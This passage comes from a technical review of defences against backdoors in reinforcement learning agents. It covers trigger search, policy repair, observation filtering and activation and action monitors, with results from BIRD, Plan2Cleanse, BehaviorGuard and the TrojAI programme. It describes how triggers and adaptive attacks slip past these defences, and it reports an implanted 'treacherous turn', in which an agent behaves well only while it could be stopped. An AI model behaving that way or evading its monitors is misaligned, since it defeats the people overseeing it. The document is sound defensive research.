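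To repair an agent, the defender takes the recorded games in which it failed and replaces its bad actions with ones that earn a higher return. The defender can find these by further play, or copy them from an agent without a backdoor if one is available. The defender then trains the suspect agent to imitate the corrected games, mixed with normal ones. This repair gave a win rate at least 3% higher than the further training tried in the BackdooRL paper. A full search took about six hours on one graphics card, and the repair took about two more.

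Guo and colleagues also found that a backdoor that makes the agent fail more slowly can escape detection, though it does less harm.

### Searching the opponent's moves with a tree

*Plan2Cleanse* keeps the aim of lowering the agent's return but does not train an opponent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that builds a tree of possible moves and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. Here, a branch is promising if the suspect agent does badly in it. After each simulated move, the method updates its estimate of how much harm that move can lead to:

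$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow -r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

In this formula, $a$ is the opponent's move, $r$ is the agent's reward and $a'$ ranges over the next moves tried so far. Because the formula takes the maximum, one very damaging continuation is enough to make an earlier move look promising, even if its other continuations are harmless. The robots' moves are continuous, so the tree cannot list them all. Instead, the search sometimes picks a new move at random and otherwise picks one close to the most damaging move found so far.

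The defender needs a simulator but not the agent's weights or any clean data. The researchers built ten backdoored policies for each task, following BackdooRL's method. The tasks included robot contests and a simulated wireless network in which one phone's signals can make the controller disrupt other users' connections. The table gives the share of random seeds for which each search found a working trigger.

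| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four-legged robots | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robots | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Wireless network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Wireless network, trigger works fairly often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Wireless network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

PolicyCleanse did hardly better than random moves on four-legged robots, so success there is weak evidence that a search method is good. The last three rows are more informative. As the trigger became less reliable, PolicyCleanse's success rate fell from 94.9% to 12.1%, while Plan2Cleanse still found a trigger with 73.5% of seeds. Tree search can also miss rare triggers, and the paper recommends repeating it with several seeds.

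The search found no triggers in policies without backdoors. It also raised no false alarms in 100,000 games with random noise added to the rewards. In the robot contests, it still worked when the only reward came at the end, for winning or losing. The sequences it found were closer to the real triggers than to ordinary play, which suggests it had found the implanted backdoors rather than an unrelated weakness.

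These backdoors are untargeted, because BackdooRL teaches a losing policy and not a single action. The design doesn't assume a target action either.

*Plan2Cleanse* protects the agent without retraining it. While the agent is in use, the method compares the opponent's moves with the triggers it found earlier. When a move is close to a known trigger, the method simulates several alternatives to the agent's next action and picks the one with the best short-term return. In the wireless network, this restored the average data rate to above 11.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.1 for a controller without a backdoor.

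The results for robots are harder to interpret. With the trigger present, the humanoid's win rate rose from 34.7% to 53.3% with planning, while an agent without a backdoor won 47.0% of games. Part of the gain must come from the planning itself, which can improve an agent whether or not it has a backdoor, so a fairer comparison would have given the same planner to the agent without a backdoor. For four-legged robots, PolicyCleanse's retraining did better, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3%.

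Planning also takes time. Each replaced action took about 2,000 simulated steps in the robot contests. In the wireless network it took about 50, or 26 milliseconds, which was fast enough for that task.

### Comparing the critic's estimate with the real score

Finding a trigger that is a patch on the screen requires a different search, because there is no opponent to train. In many backdoor attacks, the attacker falsifies rewards on triggered steps, which can teach the critic that triggered states are valuable when they lead to failure. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) therefore looks for a pattern that raises the critic's estimate, then checks whether that pattern lowers the agent's real score.

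The defender needs the policy, its critic and a clean environment. If $\Delta$ is the change to the observation, the core of the search is

$$\max_{\Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\, Q(s+\Delta, a)\right]$$

The sum is the estimated value of the altered state under the agent's own policy. Two further terms favour patterns that cover few pixels and form a solid patch, because scattered dots are more likely to be accidental weaknesses than triggers. The defender then adds the pattern to every observation, plays a number of games and computes

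$$\phi = \frac{\text{return with the pattern} - \text{return without it}}{\text{largest possible difference in return}}$$

Chen and colleagues call a policy backdoored if $\phi$ is −0.9 or lower.

Searching for patterns that raise the critic's value estimate helps avoid mistaking a clean agent's ordinary weaknesses for a backdoor. Many patterns would lower a clean agent's score, but its critic was trained on real rewards, so a pattern that raises the estimate should improve the agent's play or make little difference. This is not guaranteed, because the critic was never trained on screens with an artificial patch and could overestimate their value.

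BIRD's main Atari experiments used TrojDRL's untargeted attack, which Chen and colleagues consider harder to detect than the targeted one. BIRD doesn't need a target action, and it may even work better against the untargeted attack. That attack rewards every action on a triggered screen, so the critic should learn to assign all such screens a high value. The strong targeted attack's false rewards average out to 0, so they may hardly change the state's value.

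For each attack and game, the researchers tested five backdoored and five honest policies. They report F1 scores, which are at most 1 and which missed backdoors and false alarms both lower. BIRD scored 1.0 on Space Invaders and 0.909 on Q\*bert. With five policies of each kind, 0.909 means it caught every backdoor and wrongly flagged one honest policy.

The Q\*bert experiment also directly compared loss of return with pattern size, the clue Neural Cleanse relies on. Using the same recovered patterns, Chen and colleagues replaced $\phi$ with pattern size and chose the best threshold they could find. The score fell from 0.909 to 0.571. This is strong evidence for using return, because the test was the only thing that changed.

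BIRD did worse on BackdooRL's You Shall Not Pass contest, scoring 0.667, which is what a detector would get by flagging all ten policies. BackdooRL implants its backdoor by imitation, without false rewards, so there may be no inflated estimate for BIRD to find.

The same problem should arise with several other attacks, judging by their designs. SleeperNets cancels the return that normally follows a triggered step. In the earlier two-action task, this makes the triggered state worth 1, compared with 9 for the clean one, so a search for high values would lead away from the trigger. Daze leaves all rewards correct, and InfrectroRL edits the policy after training. Chen and colleagues also consider an attacker who supplies an accurate critic with a backdoored policy.

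### Repairing a policy with an imperfect copy of the trigger

The pattern BIRD recovers often differs from the real trigger. When Chen and colleagues retrained the agent to play well with the recovered pattern on the screen, it usually remained vulnerable to the real trigger. But the two patterns strongly activated many of the same neurons, so BIRD resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered pattern before it retrains the policy on the game's real rewards. It also limits how far the agent's action probabilities on clean screens can move from their old values.

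The table shows the average scores of the five untargeted agents in each game. Ordinary retraining means further play in a clean environment.

| Game | No trigger, before repair | Trigger, before repair | Trigger, after ordinary retraining | Trigger, after BIRD | No trigger, after BIRD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 11 | 269 | 320 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 21 | 543 | 529 |
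| Q\*bert | 13,488 | 150 | 173 | 12,694 | 13,389 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | 159 | 1,686 | 1,741 |

Ordinary retraining achieved almost nothing, while BIRD restored 89% to 98% of the normal score. Its main drawback was in Space Invaders, where it lowered the score without the trigger by 13%. Resetting the neurons was essential in the attacks on Q\*bert and on a team of cooperating agents in a combat game. The team won 90.7% of triggered games with the reset and 6.7% without it.

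These are the best recovery figures for untargeted backdoors among the defences in this section. They measure how the repaired agents respond to the trigger that Chen and colleagues implanted, but they do not rule out a second trigger, since the method assumes each policy has only one backdoor.

SHINE, a 2024 defence by Yuan, Guo and colleagues, also retrains the policy. According to *Plan2Cleanse*, it reconstructs a trigger patch and then trains the agent to ignore it. SHINE needs the policy's weights but no clean data, and is meant for environments where the trigger may already be present. Nothing in this account requires a target action. *Plan2Cleanse* reports that running SHINE's official code on Atari games did not reproduce the published performance, even after correspondence with SHINE's first author, but does not give the scores obtained. The Atari agents had targeted backdoors, so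 even a successful reproduction would not have shown how well SHINE handles untargeted ones.

### A different test for Atari patches

On Atari, *Plan2Cleanse* looks for changes in the agent's chosen action rather than for low return. It divides the screen into 49 squares and paints over one at a time, using the colours around it. If only one of the 49 squares changes the action when painted over, that square gets a vote. Over many screens, a square containing a real trigger should collect most of the votes.

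This test only needs the agent's action to change, so it does not require a target action. But it may work poorly on an agent that plays at random when triggered. Such an agent rates its actions almost equally, so small changes anywhere on the screen could alter its choice, and the method discards screens on which more than one square has this effect. The researchers tested it only on targeted backdoors implanted with SleeperNets.

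The evidence behind some verdicts is also thin. For agents with a square trigger, only 15 of 1,000 screens produced a vote, and 14 of them were for the right place. An agent without a backdoor, shown the same kind of screens, produced 18 votes, 9 of them for a single square. The researchers dismiss that result because 9 votes are less than 1% of all the screens, but the votes for the real backdoor were only 1.4%.

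Once the method had located the patch, replanning worked fairly well. With the trigger present, the average Breakout score rose from 16.25 to 20.50, compared with 22.93 without the trigger. BIRD reached 19.90 in the same experiment, but the paper gives identical averages and spreads for BIRD with and without the trigger. Separate measurements rarely agree so exactly, so the comparison with BIRD needs checking.

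### Losses too small to flag

Every search based on return needs a threshold, and a strict one misses moderate damage. BIRD's threshold of −0.9 requires a pattern to lower the agent's return by at least 90% of the largest possible difference. If that difference is about equal to the agent's normal score, even the real trigger only just passes in Seaquest, where it lowers return by 91.5%. TrojanentRL, which hides in a software component, cut returns by 41% to 78% in three Atari games. At this threshold, BIRD would miss backdoors of that strength even if it recovered the trigger accurately.

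A looser threshold would catch more of them but would also flag more clean policies. Chen and colleagues chose −0.9 to avoid false alarms, but some still occurred. They repeated the Space Invaders test with backdoors that used larger or differently shaped triggers, and compared them each time with the same five clean policies. BIRD flagged none of the five in the original test, but a score of 0.833 in one repetition implies that it flagged two. A defender who ran the search only once could therefore reach the wrong verdict by chance.

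In the wireless network, both PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse found triggers less easily when users were close to an honest base station, because its strong signal masked the backdoor's effect. For users far away, Plan2Cleanse succeeded with 72% of seeds and PolicyCleanse with 40%.

Return also reflects only what the reward function measures. If a driving agent is rewarded for speed but not penalised for passing too close to cyclists, a trigger that makes it pass too close may leave the return unchanged. *Plan2Cleanse* suggests adding signals for safety violations or other failures to the search. The fall test for humanoid robots already does something similar. In both cases, the defender has to know in advance which failures matter.

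### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest tests of backdoor detection in agents come from TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,912 agents that the programme's evaluators built for four tasks. Across the whole programme, about half of the models had backdoors. Research teams submitted detection software, and the evaluators ran it on agents the teams had not seen.

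In two of the tasks, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without stepping into lava. In the third, it remembers an object and finds the matching one, and in the fourth, it drives a simulated vehicle to a target while avoiding an obstacle. The trigger reverses the goal, so the agent heads for lava, the wrong object or the obstacle. Reese and colleagues do not call these backdoors untargeted, but the backdoors fit the definition because the agent has to choose different actions in different positions to reach the wrong place. In three of the tasks, the trigger could occur naturally. In the driving task, for example, it is the way other objects move around the agent.

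Detection worked well. The table gives the average AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored agent more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Agents tested | Detectors included | Average AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lava in random places | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Remembering an object | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Driving to a target | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

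These averages include only detectors that met a minimum standard, so they describe the better submissions. The teams could also practise on a published set of agents from the same task, whereas a user who downloads a single policy may have nothing to compare it with. The results show that untargeted backdoors can be detected, but not that searching for low return works, because detectors could inspect a model's weights directly. Reese and colleagues found that weight inspection worked best on small models when reference sets were available, and some of the programme's agents had only a few small layers.

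Detectors were also less accurate on the most capable agents. In the memory task, they judged 94.9% of cases correctly when the agent's average reward without the trigger was below 0.915, and 85.4% when it was higher. The driving task showed a similar pattern. Only 5 of the 17 detectors in the memory task were right about one agent, which cannot be seen from an average AUC of 0.947.

Reese and colleagues write that false positives were a major issue throughout the programme, often because a detector had found ordinary errors in a clean but badly trained model. They also describe "natural Trojans", weaknesses that a model develops without any attacker, by learning a misleading shortcut. An outsider may be able to exploit these too, so a search that wrongly flags one as a planted backdoor has still found a security problem. They conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty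 while preserving normal performance.

The evaluators had mixed results creating more complex backdoors. They hoped to see a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well while an observer could stop it and changes its behaviour afterwards. No treacherous turn arose from ordinary training in the environments they tried, but they could easily implant similar behaviour through poisoned data or imitation.

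The evaluators also tried to implant backdoors in agents that act in groups. This work was brief because the programme had other priorities, and its success was largely limited to one published experiment, in which they retrained an existing agent in a pursuit game with altered rewards. Reese and colleagues expect backdoors in groups to be much harder to find, especially if several agents each carry out a small part of the harmful behaviour, but the programme did not test this. A search that changes one agent's observations and watches for a large loss could miss such a backdoor, because no single agent would need to do much damage.

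## Filtering observations and monitoring behaviour during use

A search before deployment can miss a trigger, and a user who has downloaded a policy may be unable to retrain it. Some defences therefore leave the policy unchanged and protect it while it runs. State sanitisation filters each observation before it reaches the policy, removing whatever does not resemble clean data. Other methods monitor the agent's neurons or actions for signs of a trigger.

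### Discarding what does not vary in clean play

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a filter for users who can run a policy but cannot retrain it. Users don't need the weights or the training data, but they do need to run the policy for some time in an environment without triggers. For example, someone who downloads a driving policy could run it for a few days on a closed track.

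An observation is a list of $D$ numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The defender collects $n$ clean observations, subtracts their average, and computes the covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j s_j^\top$$

This matrix records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Its eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_D$ are directions at right angles to one another, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_D$ measure how much the clean observations vary along each. The defender keeps the first $d$ directions, which span the "safe subspace" $E$, and replaces every new observation with its projection:

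$$\text{Proj}_E(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^\top s$$

One experiment used the game Boxing, with an agent that reads 32 numbers from the game's memory instead of the screen. One of these numbers is always 0 in clean play, and the trigger sets it to 255. Clean observations do not vary in that direction, so the projection discards it and the number returns to 0. The projection also removes a square painted on a part of the Breakout screen where nothing normally changes.

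If a trigger $\delta$ lies entirely outside the safe subspace, its projection is zero, so

$$\pi\big(\text{Proj}_E(s+\delta)\big) = \pi\big(\text{Proj}_E(s)\big)$$

The policy receives the same input with or without the trigger, so it does not matter whether the trigger would have caused one fixed action, random play or the worst possible play. Unlike Neural Cleanse and STRIP, which look for a favoured output, this method never examines the outputs.

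Bharti and colleagues tested both kinds of backdoor. The triggered Boxing agent walks up to its opponent and takes punches without fighting back, which minimises its return and makes the backdoor untargeted. The triggered Breakout agent stands still, so its backdoor is targeted. With enough clean data, both sanitised agents scored about as well on average with the trigger as the original agents had without it. Each average came from four trials of five games.

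The defender also has to choose $d$. If it is too small, the filter discards information the agent needs, and if it is too large, the filter can let the trigger through. In both games, variation dropped sharply after a certain number of directions, and the researchers set $d$ there. They kept 24 of the 32 directions in Boxing and about 20,000 of 28,224 in Breakout.

### The guarantee

Bharti and colleagues also proved a limit on how much return the sanitised agent can lose. Let $V^*$ be the best possible return in the clean environment and $\hat{V}$ the sanitised agent's return when an attacker is using the trigger. With enough clean samples, it is highly probable that

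$$V^* - \hat{V} \leq \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} \; + \; \epsilon$$

The first term is the loss from discarding real information. It grows with the variation along the discarded directions and with $L$, the upper limit on how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change as the observation changes. The second term, $\epsilon$, is the error from estimating the safe subspace with limited data. The number of samples needed for a given $\epsilon$ is proportional to $D/\big((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2\big)$ and also depends on other factors.

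The theorem allows the trigger to change at every step and to depend on everything that has happened so far, but it requires the trigger to lie entirely outside the safe subspace. It also assumes that the policy plays optimally without the trigger, that its action probabilities change smoothly, and that triggered observations are not too large on average.

The bound is too loose to certify a typical agent. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no agent can lose more than 100. The first term multiplies the discarded variation by $10{,}000L$, so it can easily exceed that limit. Even if every other factor in the sample requirement were 1, keeping $\epsilon$ below 10 in Breakout would take about 28 billion clean samples, while the experiments used at most about 37,000. The theorem is more useful for showing what the method depends on than for predicting an agent's score.

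The published score plots show the sanitised agents only with the trigger present. Yu and colleagues later measured how the filter affects scores without the trigger. On Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, the sanitised agents kept only 39% to 54% of their normal score. With the trigger, sanitisation raised the Breakout score from 33 to 221, but the agent scored 445 with neither the trigger nor the filter.

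Too little clean data may explain part of this loss. In their timing tests, Yu and colleagues gave the method ten games of at most 2,000 steps each, for a maximum of 20,000 observations. If they did the same when measuring scores, they used fewer than the 32,768 observations originally used to choose $d$ for Breakout. The filter may also blur small but important objects such as the ball, which covers only a few pixels.

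### Triggers made from ordinary objects

The safe subspace cannot exclude a trigger made from things that vary in normal play. An in-distribution trigger, one that could occur naturally in the agent's environment, may be made this way. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) gives an early example in which an agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. The trigger is a short line of the game's ordinary lava squares that forms a cross or a T with a longer line.

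In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) built backdoored agents for four tasks, three of which had in-distribution triggers. The table's last column gives the share of agents that showed the harmful behaviour in at least 95% of triggered episodes.

| Task | Trigger | Could it occur naturally? | Harmful behaviour | Agents that learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| LavaWorld | All the numbers in the observation shifted or scaled | No | Walks into lava | 53.8% |
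| Randomized LavaWorld | A pattern of lava squares, such as a cross | Yes | Walks into the pattern | 13.4% |
| Colorful Memory | A particular sequence of wall colours | Yes | Chooses the wrong object | 67.2% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Moving obstacles in set positions around a robot car | Yes, at any one moment | Drives to the hazard | 99.6% |

Like the goal-reversing backdoors in the TrojAI programme, none of these has a target action.

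An attacker can set off an in-distribution trigger by arranging objects in the environment, without tampering with the data that passes from the sensor to the policy. But the trigger can also appear by chance during testing. In Colorful Memory, one trigger consists of three wall squares, each in one of six colours, so a random wall matches it in one game out of 216 on average. A user who tested the agent for 500 games would have about a 90% chance of seeing it. Another trigger uses nine squares and would appear about once in ten million games, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. Ashcraft and colleagues also found that backdoored agents often misbehaved when the wall only resembled the trigger, until the researchers changed the training to prevent this.

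Some of the harm may come from the trigger itself. In Randomized LavaWorld, agents without a backdoor walked into the lava cross in about a quarter of triggered episodes, while the backdoored agents selected for analysis did so in 93%.

It is also unclear which triggers count as in-distribution. In the robot-car task, two obstacles might briefly occupy the trigger positions by chance, but they would almost never stay there as the car moved. Ashcraft and colleagues consider the trigger in-distribution because their agents see only one moment at a time. They leave open whether it would also be in-distribution for an agent with memory.

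### A missing tile in Breakout

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis tested state sanitisation on a Breakout agent whose trigger was a missing tile in the wall. The filter did not remove the trigger, and the agent's score did not improve. Collecting more clean samples did not help, and changing the number of directions made little difference. In the same tests, the filter removed a small white square from the corner of the screen.

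Tiles often disappear in Breakout, so the pixels that show them vary in clean play and the filter has to keep them. The filter measures variation along directions and cannot rule out particular combinations of values. Suppose a front tile always breaks before the one behind it. With the front tile listed first, and 1 for a tile that is present and 0 for one that is gone, clean play contains the pairs (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), but never (1, 0). The two values still vary separately, so the safe subspace includes the whole plane and (1, 0) passes through unchanged.

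The researchers call the missing tile in-distribution because it looks like something from the game, but they add that the game's mechanics make it practically impossible for it to occur naturally. If so, it does not strictly meet the usual definition of in-distribution. The filter fails either way, because the trigger lies inside the safe subspace.

The backdoor in this experiment was targeted. The same filter should fail against an untargeted backdoor with the same trigger, since the policy would still receive observations with the tile missing.

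### Full recovery in a radio network

Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, report much better results with the same kind of filter. They studied mobile networks in which operators install control programs from outside vendors. The agent observes 160 numbers, made up of eight measurements, such as data rate and signal strength, at each of 20 time steps. One of its two actions maintains the quality of service and the other degrades it. The filter keeps 20 directions and raises an alarm if the part it discards is unusually large.

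The researchers implanted targeted backdoors with versions of TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. The filter recovered 100% of the lost return in all four cases, and its alarm separated triggered observations from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98 to 1.00.

However, the researchers built these triggers in a way that guaranteed they satisfied the theorem's main assumption. They took a change to the network measurements, removed the part inside the safe subspace, and used the rest as the trigger. According to the equation above, projection will remove such a trigger whichever attack implanted it. The experiment confirms that the defender can estimate the subspace accurately and that the agent still works with 20 directions.

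The researchers then used the whole change as the trigger. The second column below gives the length of the trigger's component outside the safe subspace as a percentage of the trigger's total length. The last column is for an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct clean observations.

| Attack | Part outside the safe subspace | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by autoencoder |
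|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Projection worked only when nearly all of the trigger lay outside the subspace. The alarm also failed on the three attacks where recovery was poor, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.62. Some triggered observations looked more normal than clean ones. Uddin and colleagues conclude that the share of the trigger outside the subspace predicts recovery, but they base this on only four attacks. A second table in the paper lists recovery for SleeperNets as 7.5% instead of 22.1%, apparently with the same method, so the exact figures are uncertain.

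The autoencoder is more promising. Unlike a linear projection, it can learn which combinations of measurements occur together, even though it trained only on clean observations. It might therefore remove triggers like the missing tile. Nobody has shown this for Breakout, where the reconstruction would also have to preserve every detail the agent needs.

### Monitoring neurons

A backdoored policy must respond to its trigger, so the trigger should affect the network's activations even if it looks ordinary on the screen. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis tested this in LavaWorld, using a lava cross as the trigger. They compared 1,000 episodes in which the agent could see the goal with 1,000 in which it could see the trigger. Many of the actor's 256 neurons behaved differently between the two sets.

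The detector needs access to the agent's weights but not to triggered examples. It records the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and sets a normal range for each neuron, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It flags an episode if too many activations fall outside their ranges. The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers used triggered episodes to choose the best combination from nine sets of ranges and 80 alarm thresholds. A real defender would have to choose without such episodes. The results also come from only one backdoored agent. The researchers did not try the detector on the Breakout agent with the missing tile, so they have not shown that it works where sanitisation failed.

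A false-alarm rate of 3% could also be too high in practice. If the trigger appeared in one episode out of 1,000, the detector would raise about 30 false alarms for each real one. The researchers suggest handing control to a person after an alarm, but a driver might start to ignore alarms that were so often false. The detector also judges whole episodes, so its warning could come after the agent has walked into the lava.

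The method does not depend on a target action. The backdoored agent could use any moves to reach the lava, so the backdoor tested was untargeted.

### Monitoring actions

*BehaviorGuard*, by Yu and colleagues, monitors the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. From clean play, the defender calculates the average probability $\mu_k$ of each action $k$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_k$. At each step of a game, the method measures how many standard deviations the current probability $p_k$ lies from that average, and combines the results for all $K$ actions into a drift score:

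$$z_k = \frac{p_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k} \qquad\qquad \text{drift} = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2}{2}$$

A tiny constant added to $\sigma_k$ prevents division by zero. To judge a whole policy, BehaviorGuard combines its average drift with the share of steps with rare drift scores. It flags the policy if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean play.

To protect an agent during a game, the method treats a step as abnormal if its drift score is above the 95th percentile. After five abnormal steps in a row, it starts replacing about half of the agent's actions, chosen at random, with the action that was most common at the same point in clean games. If steps were independent, five false alarms in a row would happen about three times in ten million. Successive steps are usually similar, so the true rate is likely to be higher.

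The drift score should detect targeted backdoors better than backdoors that cause random play. Suppose that in clean play each of Breakout's four actions has an average probability of 25%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A triggered agent that moves left 97% of the time has a drift score of 3.84. An agent that gives every action a probability of 25% has a score of 0, because it matches the averages. The formula compares the agent with its average behaviour over all states, so random play scores low even in states where it is wrong, such as when the ball is about to drop.

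Yu and colleagues did test BehaviorGuard on TrojDRL's untargeted attack, and it worked better than this example suggests:

| Game | No trigger, no defence | Targeted trigger, no defence | Untargeted trigger, no defence | Untargeted trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 212.5 | 495.4 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 357.1 | 760.3 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 141.2 | 716.6 | 1,668.8 |
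| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 20.0 |

The untargeted backdoors in this test were weak. In the first three games, the triggered agents kept 43% to 49% of their normal score, whereas the untargeted agents in the BIRD experiments kept less than 9% in the same games. An agent that plays almost half as well as usual is probably not choosing actions at random, so its action probabilities may still drift noticeably. Yu and colleagues report that protection was less stable against the untargeted attack than against the targeted ones.

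The protected agents' high scores are also hard to explain. The replacement actions come from a fixed list that ignores where the ball is, and the infected policy still chooses about half of the actions. Yet the protected Breakout agent scored higher than the original agent did without a trigger. A fixed list could work if every game unfolded in almost the same way, but the paper does not show that this happens. It attributes the above-normal scores to "regularization effects" without testing that explanation.

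BehaviorGuard also did well against BackdooRL agents, which play to lose when triggered. In the game You Shall Not Pass, it raised the triggered agent's win rate from 18.3% to 47.8%, close to the normal 48.7%. It is unclear how the method scored these agents, because their movements are continuous, but the drift formula is written for a list of actions and the paper leaves continuous actions to future work.

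BehaviorGuard does not depend on rewards, which should help against attacks that keep false rewards within the normal range. Against one such attack, it recovered all the lost performance, compared with 64% for BIRD and 72% for SHINE. The paper does not test attackers who deliberately keep the drift small, but Rathbun and colleagues showed with Q-Incept that an attack designed around a known defence can get past it.

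*PolicyGuard* monitors states and actions together, so it can detect an unusual action in a familiar state. It trains a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to predict the outcome of clean games from the agent's observations and actions. High uncertainty at a step suggests that the step is unlike anything in the training data. The model needs complete games, so the method inserts the current step into recorded clean games instead of waiting for the current game to finish.

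The average AUC was 0.856 for triggers in the observation and 0.859 for triggers made from an opponent's moves. The second figure is evidence about untargeted backdoors, because the agents with opponent-move triggers fail as fast as they can. The paper also shows that the model's uncertainty about a clean step approaches zero as the defender collects more clean games. This supports a low rate of false alarms but doesn't guarantee high uncertainty on triggered steps.

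### The costs of protection

The table compares what four methods require. The running times for state sanitisation and BehaviorGuard come from Yu and colleagues' Atari tests, in which 1,000 games took 13.75 minutes without a defence.

| Method | Clean data | Score without a trigger | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State sanitisation | At most 24 observations in Boxing; tens of thousands in Breakout | 39% to 54% of normal in three Atari games | None, because it filters every observation | 5.6 times the normal running time |
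| ORAN-DEFEND | 2,048 observations | Not reported | About 1% of clean observations, by design | Very small |
| Activation detector | 10,000 episodes | Unchanged unless there is an alarm | 3% of episodes | Very small |
| BehaviorGuard | 1,000 episodes | About normal or slightly higher | About 5% of clean runs, by design | 18% longer than normal |

The amount of computation a projection takes depends mainly on the size of the observation. With 28,224 numbers in each Breakout observation, one projection takes about 800 million multiplications. For the radio agent, with 160 numbers and 20 directions, it takes only about 6,400. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis found that sanitising their Breakout agent took several days, longer than training it. Yu and colleagues needed a little over two hours, including preparation, but the two tests may have involved different amounts of work.

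A monitor also needs a safe response to an alarm. BehaviorGuard's replacement actions add little delay but ignore the current state. Plan2Cleanse chooses better-informed replacements by simulating the alternatives, but this takes longer. A human operator may react too slowly to prevent a car crash.

All these methods rely on clean data, and a few triggered samples can spoil it. When Uddin and colleagues estimated the safe subspace from data in which 10% of the observations contained a trigger, the filter treated part of the trigger as normal. With the full BadRL trigger, recovery fell from 99.9% to zero. BehaviorGuard's baseline can also go out of date when the agent meets new opponents or its owner updates the policy. The defender then has to find a trustworthy environment and measure normal behaviour again.
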